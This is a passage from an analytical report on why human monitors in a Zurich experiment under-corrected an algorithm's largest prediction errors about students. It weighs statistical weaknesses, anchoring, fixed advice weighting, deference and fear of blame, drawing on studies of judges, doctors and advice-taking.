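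Sele and Chugunova present the results about large errors and about low and high recommendations separately, and don't say in the article whether the same students account for both. A list of the 20 students with each one's recommendation, true result and override rate would show whether they do.

There is no general reason to expect larger errors at the ends of a percentile scale. If anything, they are more likely in the middle, because a prediction of 50 can be too high or too low by as much as 50, whereas a prediction of 80 can't be too low by more than 20. If the large errors did fall mostly on low and high recommendations, it was probably by chance. If five large errors fell at random on 20 students, four or more would land on the ten with low or high recommendations about 15 percent of the time.

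The order of the students could have had a similar effect. Everyone saw them in the same sequence, so if several of the badly predicted ones came late, people would have made smaller overrides because they were tired of the task. A random order for each participant would have prevented this.

### Five students

All of these worries come from the small number of students, only about five of them with large errors. The low p-values reflect the thousands of decisions the 184 monitors made, roughly 920 about large errors and 2,760 about small ones, but the comparison is between about five students with large errors and fifteen with small ones.

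In their ordinary regressions, Sele and Chugunova clustered the standard errors by participant. This accounts for the fact that one person's 20 decisions are not independent, since some people change nearly everything and others hardly anything. They made no similar allowance for the 184 decisions about each student, which are not independent either. Their margins of error therefore show how much the result might vary if other people judged the same 20 students, but not how much it might vary with 20 other students, which is what matters for applying the result elsewhere.

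*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) cites warnings about this problem that go back to 1973. It describes the "substantial biases" that arise when researchers account for variation among participants but not among stimuli, which are the pictures, words or, here, student profiles that participants respond to.

*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small made-up dataset. Ten 18-year-olds and ten 75-year-olds rate the attractiveness of ten young faces on a scale from 1 to 7. The younger group's average is 3.89 and the older group's is 3.30. About half of that gap comes from one face, which the young rate at 4.8 and the old at 1.8, so the young raters may simply have liked that one face. Without it, the gap falls from 0.59 to 0.32. A test that treats only the raters as a sample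 gives p = 0.029, which would suggest that young people find young faces more attractive. A test across the faces gives p = 0.106, and one that treats both raters and faces as samples gives p = 0.144.

Real results can weaken just as much. In brain-scanning research, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that standardised effects often fell by half or more once the analysis treated stimuli as a sample. In a survey of 100 articles in the field, more than 60 clearly needed this analysis.

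The Zurich comparison is more easily distorted by a few unusual cases than the one with the faces. Both age groups rated the same ten faces, so an unusually attractive face would tend to raise both averages, and the effects would partly cancel out. In Zurich, the students with large errors and those with small errors were different people, so anything unusual about the five students directly affects the comparison.

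It's possible to work out roughly how much variation between students would be enough to undermine the result. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the students' average override sizes, with unchanged cases counted as zero. For a comparison of 5 students with 15, the standard error of the difference is

*s* × √(1/5 + 1/15) ≈ 0.52*s*

With so few students, a difference has to be about 2.1 times its standard error to reach the usual 5 percent level. The reported difference of 1.5 percentiles does so only if *s* is below about 1.4, which is narrow for an average override of 6.9. Ordinary differences between profiles could easily produce a wider spread. The evidence for a difference in override rates is even weaker. A gap of 4 percentage points would reach the 5 percent level only if the spread between students were less than about 3.7 points. With 184 monitors, chance alone would produce a spread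 of 3 or 4 points even if changes were equally likely for every student.

The standard remedy is a mixed model with random effects for both participants and stimuli. For this experiment, a simple version would be

override size = baseline + *β* × (1 if the error is large, otherwise 0) + monitor effect + student effect + noise

The monitor effect allows some people to make bigger changes than others, and the student effect allows some profiles to receive bigger changes. The model treats both the monitors and the students as samples from larger populations. The estimate of *β* might barely change, but its margin of error would include the chance variation from which students were chosen. The student effects would also show whether one or two profiles were responsible for most of the gap, like the face in the example. Adding a term for the recommendation's distance from the middle of the scale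 could test the explanation based on low and high recommendations, although with only five badly predicted students it might be impossible to separate the two.

This would need no new data, but it might well leave the question open. Recruiting more monitors wouldn't help much, because even with ten thousand there would still be five students on one side of the comparison and fifteen on the other. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use a new but comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one. Researchers could draw a few hundred students from the same public data and show each monitor a different random 20, in random order.

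### Why the failure may stand whatever the cause

Someone could accept all of these criticisms and still agree with Sele and Chugunova about the emergency brake. A monitor who can't see large errors doesn't stop them, so the organisation has no protection against the model's worst mistakes. It makes no difference to the people affected by the decisions whether the monitor was inattentive or lacked the information to spot the errors. A flat response would also be a failure, and we should expect one from monitors who have only the information a good model uses, for these 20 students or any others.

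That seems right, and it is probably the safest lesson from the experiment, but it concerns the position the monitors were in more than how they behaved. With *v* close to zero, even the most careful monitor could not have done noticeably better than the participants who had no power to change anything. A reviewer could carefully consider every fact in the file, as the Spanish data protection authority asks, and still have no way to find the large errors. In their summary for the Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova expect results to depend on the monitor's expertise and on whether the monitor can see and reasonably process the algorithm's inputs. The split into *v* and *u* suggests a further condition, that the monitor should know something useful that the algorithm doesn't, as some professionals do.

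The right remedy depends on the cause. If monitors could not have foreseen the large errors, they would need new information. Warning them about automation bias or giving them more time would achieve nothing, and encouraging them to intervene more would make the decisions worse. If the profiles did contain signs of the large errors and the monitors failed to act on them, these measures might help, and the explanation would be how people respond to a number that is already filled in.

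## Anchoring on the recommendation and giving it a fixed weight

An irrelevant number can pull a person's estimate toward it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched the spin, said whether the share of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then estimated the share. As Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, those who saw 10 estimated 25 percent and those who saw 65 estimated 45 percent.

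Psychologists call this pull anchoring. The monitors in Zurich also saw a number first, though theirs was based on information about the student. If seeing 55 in the answer box keeps a monitor's answer close to 55, the monitor will correct too little. How the pull works determines whether monitors will also correct the worst recommendations least.

### Stopping at the first plausible answer

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring occurs because people start from the anchor and adjust too little. According to *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, people adjust until they reach an estimate that seems plausible, and often stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, and Epley and Gilovich, two psychologists who studied this step, argued that time pressure and mental load make people stop earlier. Some people never adjust because, as *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* puts it, they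 consider the initial value "good enough".

Suppose a monitor's best guess for a student would be the 58th percentile, but anything from 48 to 68 seems plausible. If the monitor starts from the recommendation and stops at the first plausible value, these are the results:

| Recommendation | Final answer | Override |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 |
| 20 | 48 | 28 |

The monitor doesn't change the recommendation of 55, although their best guess is 3 percentiles higher. In the other two cases, they move the recommendation only to the near edge of the plausible range, 10 percentiles short of their best guess. The monitor under-corrects, but the override grows quickly once the recommendation is outside the plausible range. A monitor like this would be decent at limiting large errors, at least those they can see.

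Very extreme anchors should make the override even larger. *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers* quotes a suggestion by Mussweiler and Englich that people who meet an implausible anchor may use it to generate a more plausible value, and then work from that value. A recommendation of 5 would then lead to the same answer as a recommendation of 20, so the lower recommendation would pull the answer no further, and the override would rise from 28 to 43.

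Psychologists disagree about whether people adjust in this way. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard procedure, where people compare the answer with an anchor before estimating it. One alternative is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. A monitor who asks whether 55 is right for a student may notice whatever is average about that student, which makes 55 look better than it should. This could weaken every correction, but overrides would shrink as errors grow only if the worst recommendations brought the most supporting facts to mind, and the theory doesn't predict that.

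The plausible range can produce a shrinking override if it is wider for some students than for others. Suppose a monitor's best guess is 65 for two students and the recommendation is 55 for both. The facts about the first student all point the same way, so only 60 to 70 seems plausible, and the monitor enters 60. The facts about the second student conflict, so anything from 45 to 85 seems plausible, and the monitor leaves the 55 alone. If students like the second are harder to predict, most of the large errors will be in their recommendations, and the monitor will have corrected those errors least without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

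This would add a psychological reason for the pattern in the last section, but it is untested. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how confident they were only at the end, so we can't tell whether monitors felt less sure about the students for whom the model was wrong.

Seeing a recommendation first can also push people away from it. *Advice as a form of social influence* reports five studies that compared people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who made their own estimate first and then revised it. Those who saw the advice first moved away from it, and fewer of their answers ended up near it, whereas simple anchoring predicts that they would stay closer. How confident they were in the advice helped to explain this "push-away" effect. The effect fits what the Zurich monitors did, since they saw every recommendation first and still changed 63 percent of them.

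### An answer that is already in the box

A pre-filled answer is a default as well as an anchor. An anchor affects what the person believes the answer to be, but a person can keep a default while believing something else, because keeping it takes no action. Someone who is sure that the answer is 60 may submit a pre-filled 55 because changing it isn't worth the trouble.

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first, as a strong default, and then validate or modify it. They agree with it 96.8 percent of the time. Agudo and colleagues suspect that the assessment acts as an anchor, since officials never have to state their own judgment. But the agreement rate alone can't show this, because officials would also agree this often if they thought the system was right or wanted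 to avoid the trouble of making a change.

Defaults matter most when the disagreement is small. If changing the number takes a little effort, a monitor is more likely to accept a gap of 3 percentiles than one of 30. The override rate should therefore rise with the size of the error, as long as the monitor can see the error. In Zurich, the rate instead fell from 64 to 60 percent.

### Experiments on anchoring to AI advice

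In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether people anchor on AI predictions and whether more time helps. In their smaller experiment, 47 American workers on MTurk saw ten facts about each student and predicted whether the student would pass or fail a class. They practised on 15 students, answering before they saw the model's prediction and the correct result. Then they judged 36 more with the model's prediction already on the screen.

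For eight of those 36, the researchers flipped a correct prediction, so that a profile pointing moderately towards a pass came with the recommendation "fail". Each participant did one block of questions at each of four time limits, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order. They disagreed with 48 percent of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people need time to move away from an anchor. The evidence is thin, because the estimated rise of about 1 percentage point per extra second could plausibly be as low as 0.1 or as high as 1.8.

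The other 28 predictions may be more informative. The model was wrong about a quarter of these students too, but participants disagreed with only about 10 percent of the predictions, however long they had. Even if every one of those disagreements was correct, they caught at most 40 percent of the model's own mistakes. (Collins finds the 10 percent so low that he suspects an error in the chart.)

A flipped prediction contradicted the facts on the screen, so most of its error was visible. The model's own mistakes were based on the same ten facts that participants read, so most of them probably looked reasonable. Participants clearly responded to the visible errors, overriding flipped predictions about five or six times as often as the others, but they still accepted many that they should have rejected.

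The larger experiment had 479 participants. This time the model used only seven facts, while participants also saw three important ones it lacked, which were how long the student studied, how often they went out with friends, and whether they had extra educational support. One group of 95 people worked without the model. The others saw its predictions and had either 18 seconds for every student or 10 seconds for some and 25 for others. Two of these groups got 25 seconds when the model was less than 75 percent confident, and one of the two also saw a label that showed whether the model's confidence was low or high.

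The model made almost no difference to overall accuracy. It was right 60 percent of the time, people alone 61.9 percent, and the groups with the model 61 to 61.9 percent. But when the model was unsure and wrong, people alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, and those who saw its answer only 36 to 44 percent. There were two possible answers, so people who saw a wrong recommendation could be right only by overriding it. Seeing the recommendation therefore removed about a third or more of the corrections people would otherwise have made.

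The group with extra time and the confidence label did best on those cases, at 43.8 percent. The group with extra time but no label reached 37.5 percent, barely above the constant-time group's 36.4 percent, so the benefit of extra time seen in the smaller experiment mostly did not reappear. Rastogi and colleagues had no group that saw the label without extra time, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the label.

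### Whether following good advice is a bias

Collins objects to calling any of this anchoring bias. The researchers told participants that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice students for whom this was true. In the larger experiment, the model was 60 percent accurate after the practice. Participants who believed what they had been told and seen were right to rely on the model, and the fault lay in the information they were given.

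A rough calculation supports him. Suppose someone's own judgment, which is right 62 percent of the time, says "fail", while a model with 85 percent accuracy says "pass". If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds that the model is right are

(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.62 ÷ 0.38) ≈ 3.5 to 1

or about 78 percent. Following the model is the better bet. At its real accuracy of 60 percent, the same sum gives slightly less than even odds, and following it would be a toss-up. People who believe the stated accuracy will accept many wrong predictions without reasoning badly about anything.

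Rastogi and colleagues do have a definition that could separate a bias from sensible trust. In their mathematical model, a person judges the odds of an answer by multiplying what the facts suggest, what the AI's prediction suggests and what the person believed beforehand:

odds = (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person has all three exponents at 1. Anchoring bias means *β* is above 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than its reliability justifies. But the researchers measured this bias by how often people agreed with the AI, which also rises when people believe the AI is reliable. Someone who believes the AI is 85 percent accurate and has a *β* of 1 gives its prediction odds of 5.7 to 1, and so does someone who believes it is 65 percent accurate and has a *β* of 2.8. They would give identical answers, even though the first is rational and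 the second is badly biased.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to state the AI's accuracy truthfully and find out how strong the person's other evidence is, perhaps by having people judge the same cases unaided. A bias would then show up as following the AI when the combined evidence favours the other answer. A simpler test is to use a number that everybody knows to be random, as participants believed of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, because any pull from such a number is a mistake. (The formula can't describe that effect at all. A random recommendation has odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.)

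Researchers who do compare people with a rational benchmark have often found that people rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and overlooked how far the two overlapped (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). Agarwal and Moehring (2025) later found that people respond too weakly to confident AI predictions, mostly because they are overconfident about their own information. Collins reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey and found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate. He thinks anchors are usually too weak in this kind of work.

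The Zurich result fits that view better than it fits anchoring bias, which would have kept the monitors too close to the model's recommendations. If the monitors had almost no information that the model lacked, they moved too far from those recommendations.

### One weight for every case

People may be too close to a recommendation in some cases and too far from it in others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose a simple rule that would cause both problems:

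final answer = *w* × recommendation + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

Here *w* is the weight on the algorithm. The formula by itself only rearranges the definition of *w*. It becomes a theory of behaviour with the added claim that people use much the same *w* in every case, whether or not they know something valuable that the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice weighting. Amin and colleagues also describe people who average their own view with the AI's, but those people weight each source by how reliable it is.

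In the first of their three experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. The results confirmed a bias towards naïve weighting, which makes people follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable private information and not closely enough when they don't. It raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. (Their second experiment tested whether it helps to show people which features the algorithm uses.)

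A made-up example shows why giving the algorithm's recommendation the same weight every week reduces accuracy. Suppose an algorithm predicts a shop's demand from past sales alone, so it doesn't account for promotions, which the manager knows about. Its predictions are typically off by 5 units in an ordinary week and by 80 in a week with a promotion. The manager's own estimates are typically off by 20 units every week, for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's errors.

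Any middling weight that the manager uses every week will be too low for ordinary weeks and too high for promotions.

The most accurate mix gives each source a weight in inverse proportion to its average squared error. When the algorithm is typically off by 5, its weight should be

20² ÷ (20² + 5²) ≈ 0.94

When it is off by 80, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.06. A manager who used 0.5 throughout would have typical errors of about 10 and 41 units, compared with 5 and 19 for one who used the right weights. The fixed weight about doubles the error in both kinds of week, a bigger loss than in the experiment.

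A fixed weight explains why people under-correct large errors. Take a monitor who can see the whole error, so that their own estimate is exactly right, and who always uses a weight of 0.7. They remove 30 percent of every error:

- For an error of 10, the override is 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- For an error of 40, the override is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

These are the overrides of the under-correcting monitor in this report's opening section. If the monitor could see only half of each error, the overrides would fall to 1.5 and 6, but the larger error would still get an override four times as large. An organisation that knew the weight could undo the under-correction by dividing each override by 0.3, which turns the 3 and 12 back into 10 and 40. But dividing by 0.3 would also more than triple any mistakes in the monitor's own estimates.

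A fixed weight cannot make the override smaller when the visible error is larger. To get overrides of 3 and 2 for those two errors, the weight would have to rise from 0.7 to 0.95. When the disagreement quadruples, the override shrinks only if the share of it that the monitor acts on falls to less than a quarter of what it was. The bias in the demand experiment was that people did not lower the weight on the algorithm enough when their private information was valuable. For overrides to shrink, people would have to raise that weight steeply as the disagreement grew.

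### Advice far from a person's own view

In research on ordinary advice, the weight people give the advice varies with how far they disagree with it, but mostly in the opposite direction from what would explain the Zurich result.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students in Israel for the dates of events from the last 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering every question, they saw each one again with their own answer and another student's estimate, and could revise their answer. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In the second of three studies, a computer chose advice for each of 48 participants from 120 real estimates, so that it was close to their own answer, at an intermediate distance or far away.

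The half of participants whose initial answers were more accurate gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own answer. The less accurate half showed no clear trend. Each override below is the distance between the final answer and the advice, estimated by multiplying the average distance between the initial answer and the advice by one minus the average weight.

| | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
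|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from own estimate (years) | 24 | 50 | 94 |
| **More accurate half:** weight on advice | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Override (years) | 16 | 37 | 78 |
| **Less accurate half:** weight on advice | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Override (years) | 13 | 24 | 48 |

In both halves, people's final answers were much further from outlandish advice than from advice they nearly agreed with. Among the more accurate participants, the far advice was about four times as distant as the near advice, and the override was almost five times as large. They gave the far advice a weight of 0.17, and the override would have been smaller for far advice than for near advice only if that weight had been above 0.83.

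Yaniv's third study, with 76 participants, set the distance between the advice and each person's answer by adding years to that answer or subtracting them from it. The same calculation gives overrides of about 12, 31 and 56 years for the more accurate half, and 11, 28 and 51 for the rest. Half of this advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. Participants gave somewhat more weight to the advice that pointed towards the true date, although nobody told them which advice did, so they must have remembered a little that they hadn't used in their first answers.

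Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, thought that Yaniv's three categories were too coarse. In six experiments with finer steps, they found that people gave little weight to very close or very distant advice and the most weight to advice in between. People often ignored close advice completely, apparently because it seemed to match what they already thought, but it still made them more confident. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* found a similar curve.

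Both also found that the more distant the advice was, the further people moved towards it in absolute terms. Schultze and colleagues used this to choose between two theories. Social judgment theory, which comes from research on persuasion, predicts that people move most towards moderately different opinions and dismiss extreme ones. Their data better fitted the alternative, that a bigger gap produces a bigger movement, though perhaps with diminishing returns. The choice hardly matters for overrides, because the override grows if people move by only part of the extra distance, and grows even faster if they dismiss distant advice altogether.

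The tendency to ignore small differences should have the opposite effect when a monitor's box is pre-filled with the recommendation. In the advice experiments, people started with their own answer, so ignoring the advice meant keeping their own number. In Zurich, monitors started with the recommendation, so one who thought 57 was much the same as a recommended 55 would leave the 55. Monitors would then override only when the disagreement was large, which is again the reverse of a shrinking override.

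These studies would apply to Zurich only if the worst recommendations looked outlandish, and they probably didn't. Monitors can react only to how far a recommendation is from their own view, not to how far it is from the truth. About half of the recommendations lay between 42 and 65.5 on a scale of 100. A recommendation of 55 for a student who placed at the 95th percentile is off by 40 but looks unremarkable.

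So if the monitors did see the large errors, something else must have made them trust the recommendation more as the disagreement grew. For instance, they might have thought that a surprising number must be based on something they had missed. That would be deference, and the people in Yaniv's studies, who took advice from fellow students, showed no sign of it.

### Mistakes that the monitor shares

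A monitor who gives the recommendation a fixed weight *w* changes it by (1 − *w*) times the gap between it and their own estimate. Their overrides can still shrink if their estimate is wrong in the same way as the recommendation, because there is then hardly any gap and the override is small whatever the weight.

Rastogi and colleagues' larger experiment contains some evidence of this, although they were looking for something else. The model predicted whether students would pass or fail, and the more confident it was in a wrong prediction, the larger its error. If a student fails, for example, a model that put the chance of a pass at 90 percent has made a larger error than one that put it at 60 percent. The people who worked without the model were right in 61.8 percent of the cases where it was unsure and wrong, but in only 29.8 percent of those where it was confident and wrong. They never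 saw its predictions, so they couldn't have been anchored on them. Presumably the students in the cases where the model was confident and wrong had promising circumstances but failed, or the reverse, and the same facts misled both the people and the model.

The pattern also appeared among people who saw the predictions. Participants who had extra time for the unsure cases but no confidence label overrode 37.5 percent of the model's unsure mistakes and, judging by the reported agreement rates, only about 21 percent of its confident ones. They had just 10 seconds for each confident case, so haste may explain part of the gap, but people without the model had 25 seconds for every student and showed a larger gap. The model made only about ten unsure mistakes and six confident ones across the 40 students, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Zurich result.

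The Zurich result doesn't require monitors to have shared the model's mistakes very strongly. If they gave the recommendation a weight of 0.5 throughout, the reported overrides of 7.2 percentiles where the model's errors were small and 5.8 where they were large would mean that their own views differed from the model's by an average of 14.4 and 11.6 percentiles, respectively. The gap would be only about a fifth smaller for the students the model misjudged most.

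There is less reason to expect this with percentiles than with yes-or-no predictions. Among wrong yes-or-no predictions, the confident ones are by definition the larger errors, and people are also most likely to share them. A percentile prediction that everyone agrees on isn't especially likely to be far off. With only five badly predicted students, though, it could easily have happened by chance.

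Sele and Chugunova may already have the data to check this, because they collected predictions from 200 Americans to use as human recommendations. The full set, including predictions too far from the model's to be used, should show how much people's unaided predictions differed from the model's for each student. If they differed least for the five students where the model's errors were largest, the monitors could have given every recommendation the same weight and still corrected the largest errors least.

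## Deference to the source of the recommendation

Suppose a monitor would put an unremarkable student at the 55th percentile, sees a recommendation of 90 and leaves it alone. The monitor may believe that the source generally predicts better than they do. They may fear looking foolish if they change a number that turns out to be right. Or they may think that nobody would predict 90 for such a student without a special reason. All three are deference, because the monitor follows the recommendation because of its source or the consequences of contradicting it, whatever the profile suggests. But not all three reasons would lead people to correct the largest errors least.

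### Believing that the source knows more

A general belief that the source is good applies equally to all of its recommendations. Like any fixed weight on the recommendation, it can explain why people correct errors too little, but not why their overrides would get smaller as the errors get larger.

The participants in Zurich trusted the model more than the other person. At the end of the experiment, they rated their confidence in the model's recommendations at 57 out of 100 and in the other person's at 46, although they knew the two were equally accurate on average. Because the two sources gave nearly identical numbers for each student, any difference in how participants treated them must have come almost entirely from the label.

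Sele and Chugunova found that monitors changed recommendations labelled as another person's about as often as those labelled as a model's. The estimated odds of a change were 6 percent higher for human advice, but the plausible range runs from 9 percent lower to 25 percent higher. When they made a change, monitors moved the other person's number only about 0.9 percentiles further than the model's. Favouring the model can't explain why monitors corrected large errors less, because they did the same with human advice.

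The comparison can't detect deference that applies equally to both sources. The instructions described the model as the work of thoughtful analysts in the US, and the human advisers also lived there. A student in Zurich who had never heard of the PSAT could reasonably have thought that either source knew more about American teenagers than they did. Researchers could test this by adding advice from another Zurich student. But general respect for American sources would explain only under-correction.

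### Extreme recommendations as a sign of special knowledge

Deference can shrink overrides if the monitor takes a surprising number as a sign that its source has information the monitor lacks. The Zurich experiment did not test this hypothesis.

Suppose a monitor would place two students at the 55th percentile, but the AI recommends 65 for one and 90 for the other. The monitor treats the 65 as an ordinary opinion, gives it a weight of 0.5 and enters 60. They treat the 90 as expert knowledge, give it a weight of 0.9 and enter 86.5. If both students really were at the 55th percentile, the monitor corrected an error of 10 points by 5 and an error of 35 points by only 3.5.

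Participants in Zurich were reluctant to change low and high recommendations, which fits this hypothesis but has other possible explanations. Sele and Chugunova told participants that both sources used only the information in the profiles, which counts against the hypothesis because an extreme number couldn't come from a hidden fact. Participants could still have believed that the source was better at interpreting the profiles.

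Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) provide some related evidence in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 US residents to look at 160 faces and state the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Participants could revise their answer but left it unchanged 79 percent of the time.

When the AI contradicted them, participants moved further if they had been surer of their own view. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10 percent or less moved from an average of 2.5 percent to 32 percent when the AI recommended "over". On average, this still left them below 50 percent and so rejecting the recommendation. Those who had been just below 50 percent moved by only about 8 points, but they tended to end up agreeing with the AI, since a move of that size would take someone from 45 to 53 percent.

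This result is the reverse of a shrinking override, but it doesn't fully test the hypothesis because the AI had only two possible recommendations, and neither was more extreme than the other. A proper test would show people the same student profile with a recommendation of either 65 or 90, chosen at random, and ask how much they thought the source knew.

### An extra cost for being wrong against advice

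A monitor may also follow a recommendation they believe is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who suffers more from a mistake if it went against the algorithm's recommendation.

The main example is a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost of *c*₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court has a cost of *c*₂. If the algorithm recommended jail and the release turns out badly, the judge also bears a personal cost, *Δ*, such as criticism or an investigation.

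Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, after considering everything, including the recommendation. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of *p*(*c*₂ + *Δ*), and jailing them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁. The judge therefore overrides a recommendation to jail only if

*p* ≤ *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *Δ*)

If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and there is no extra cost, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 50 percent or less. An extra cost of 1 lowers the threshold to 33 percent, and an extra cost of 3 lowers it to 20 percent. In the last case, a judge who thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of causing trouble will jail them, despite believing that release would be better for everyone else. The judge has to be at least 80 percent sure the recommendation is wrong before overriding it.

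McLaughlin and Spiess suggest several sources for the extra cost. A doctor who departs from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice suit, and a manager who hires a poor employee against a test's recommendation has more to explain. The cost can also be purely psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and may compare the result with what they would have got by following the recommendation. If losses count *λ* times as much as gains, the extra cost is (*λ* − 1)*c*₂. With *λ* = 2 and equal basic costs, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 percent even if nobody else learns of the decision.

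Overriding a recommendation is often riskier in one direction than the other. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may end up in court. Fear of blame would then discourage doctors from overriding recommendations to test, but not recommendations against testing.

### When blame suppresses corrections of the largest errors

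Monitors face the extra blame only if their override turns out to be wrong. Fear of blame therefore mostly suppresses overrides in doubtful cases and doesn't deter a monitor who is certain that the recommendation is mistaken. If larger errors are easier to see, monitors who fear blame should still correct the largest ones most reliably.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty for every override, right or wrong, which could represent the trouble of getting a supervisor's approval, as in some child welfare agencies. This penalty can make people follow a recommendation they know is wrong, but it too discourages the least valuable overrides first.

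Fear of blame can have the opposite effect when the largest errors are in the least predictable cases, because the monitor can never be sure enough in those cases to risk an override. This would give monitors a reason to leave the recommendations for unpredictable students unchanged, and the explanation based on unforeseeable error depends on such a reason.

It can also happen when the algorithm gives a yes-or-no recommendation with a risk score. In another of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the algorithm and the judge each have one clue, an independent number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The chance of a bad outcome is the average of the two clues, and both kinds of mistake count as a loss of 1. The judge can work out the algorithm's clue from its risk score, so a judge who doesn't fear blame releases the defendant whenever the average is 0.5 or less.

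Now consider only defendants who would have behaved well, for whom a recommendation to jail is an error. A risk score of 70 percent is then a larger error than a score of 55 percent. The algorithm's clue is 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the judge's own clue has to be at most 0.1 to justify release at the higher score, but only at most 0.4 at the lower one. The example implies these override rates:

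| | Risk score of 55% | Risk score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, no fear of blame | 53% | 18% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden, extra cost of 0.1 | 48% | 9% |

Even a perfectly rational judge with no fear of blame corrects the larger error less often, because a high score is good evidence of risk and the judge can't tell that this one is wrong. A small fear of blame makes the pattern worse, removing about a tenth of the overrides at the lower score and nearly half at the higher one. McLaughlin and Spiess also let the blame grow with the risk score, since releasing someone the algorithm rated very dangerous would look worse. That would deter the judge even more from overriding high scores.

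This is the clearest way deference could make overrides shrink, but it doesn't fit the Zurich study well. The recommendations there were percentiles with no risk or confidence score attached, and a participant who made a bad change faced no investigation or headlines. Participants earned the same for a wrong answer whether they had entered it themselves or accepted the recommendation. Any deterrent to overriding could only have been psychological.

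### Evidence that decision-makers respond to blame

Fear of blame probably matters more in courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky judges who decided whether defendants had to put up money to leave jail before trial. The judges already had access to an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The method for calculating the ratings did not change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant. They could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

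Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent in cases that got a recommendation, compared with high-risk cases, which got none. Some of this rise may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider ratings they could previously ignore. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

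Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state had recommended release. This fits the data, but judges might also have become more lenient because they felt obliged to follow the legislature's policy. The natural experiment created by the law can't separate these two motives.

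Elections provide a better test of fear, because they change how closely the public watches a judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who committed crimes or missed court changed little, so the added deference doesn't seem to have improved the decisions.

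Doctors also have reason to worry about liability when they override AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and then harmed a patient. Experiments in the United States suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject AI recommendations (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In another experiment, more than 1,300 participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

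Blame depends on how the doctor reached the decision. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Seventy-five percent of mock jurors blamed the radiologist when the scan was reviewed only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when it was reviewed twice. Penn State reports that mock jurors were also more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rates.

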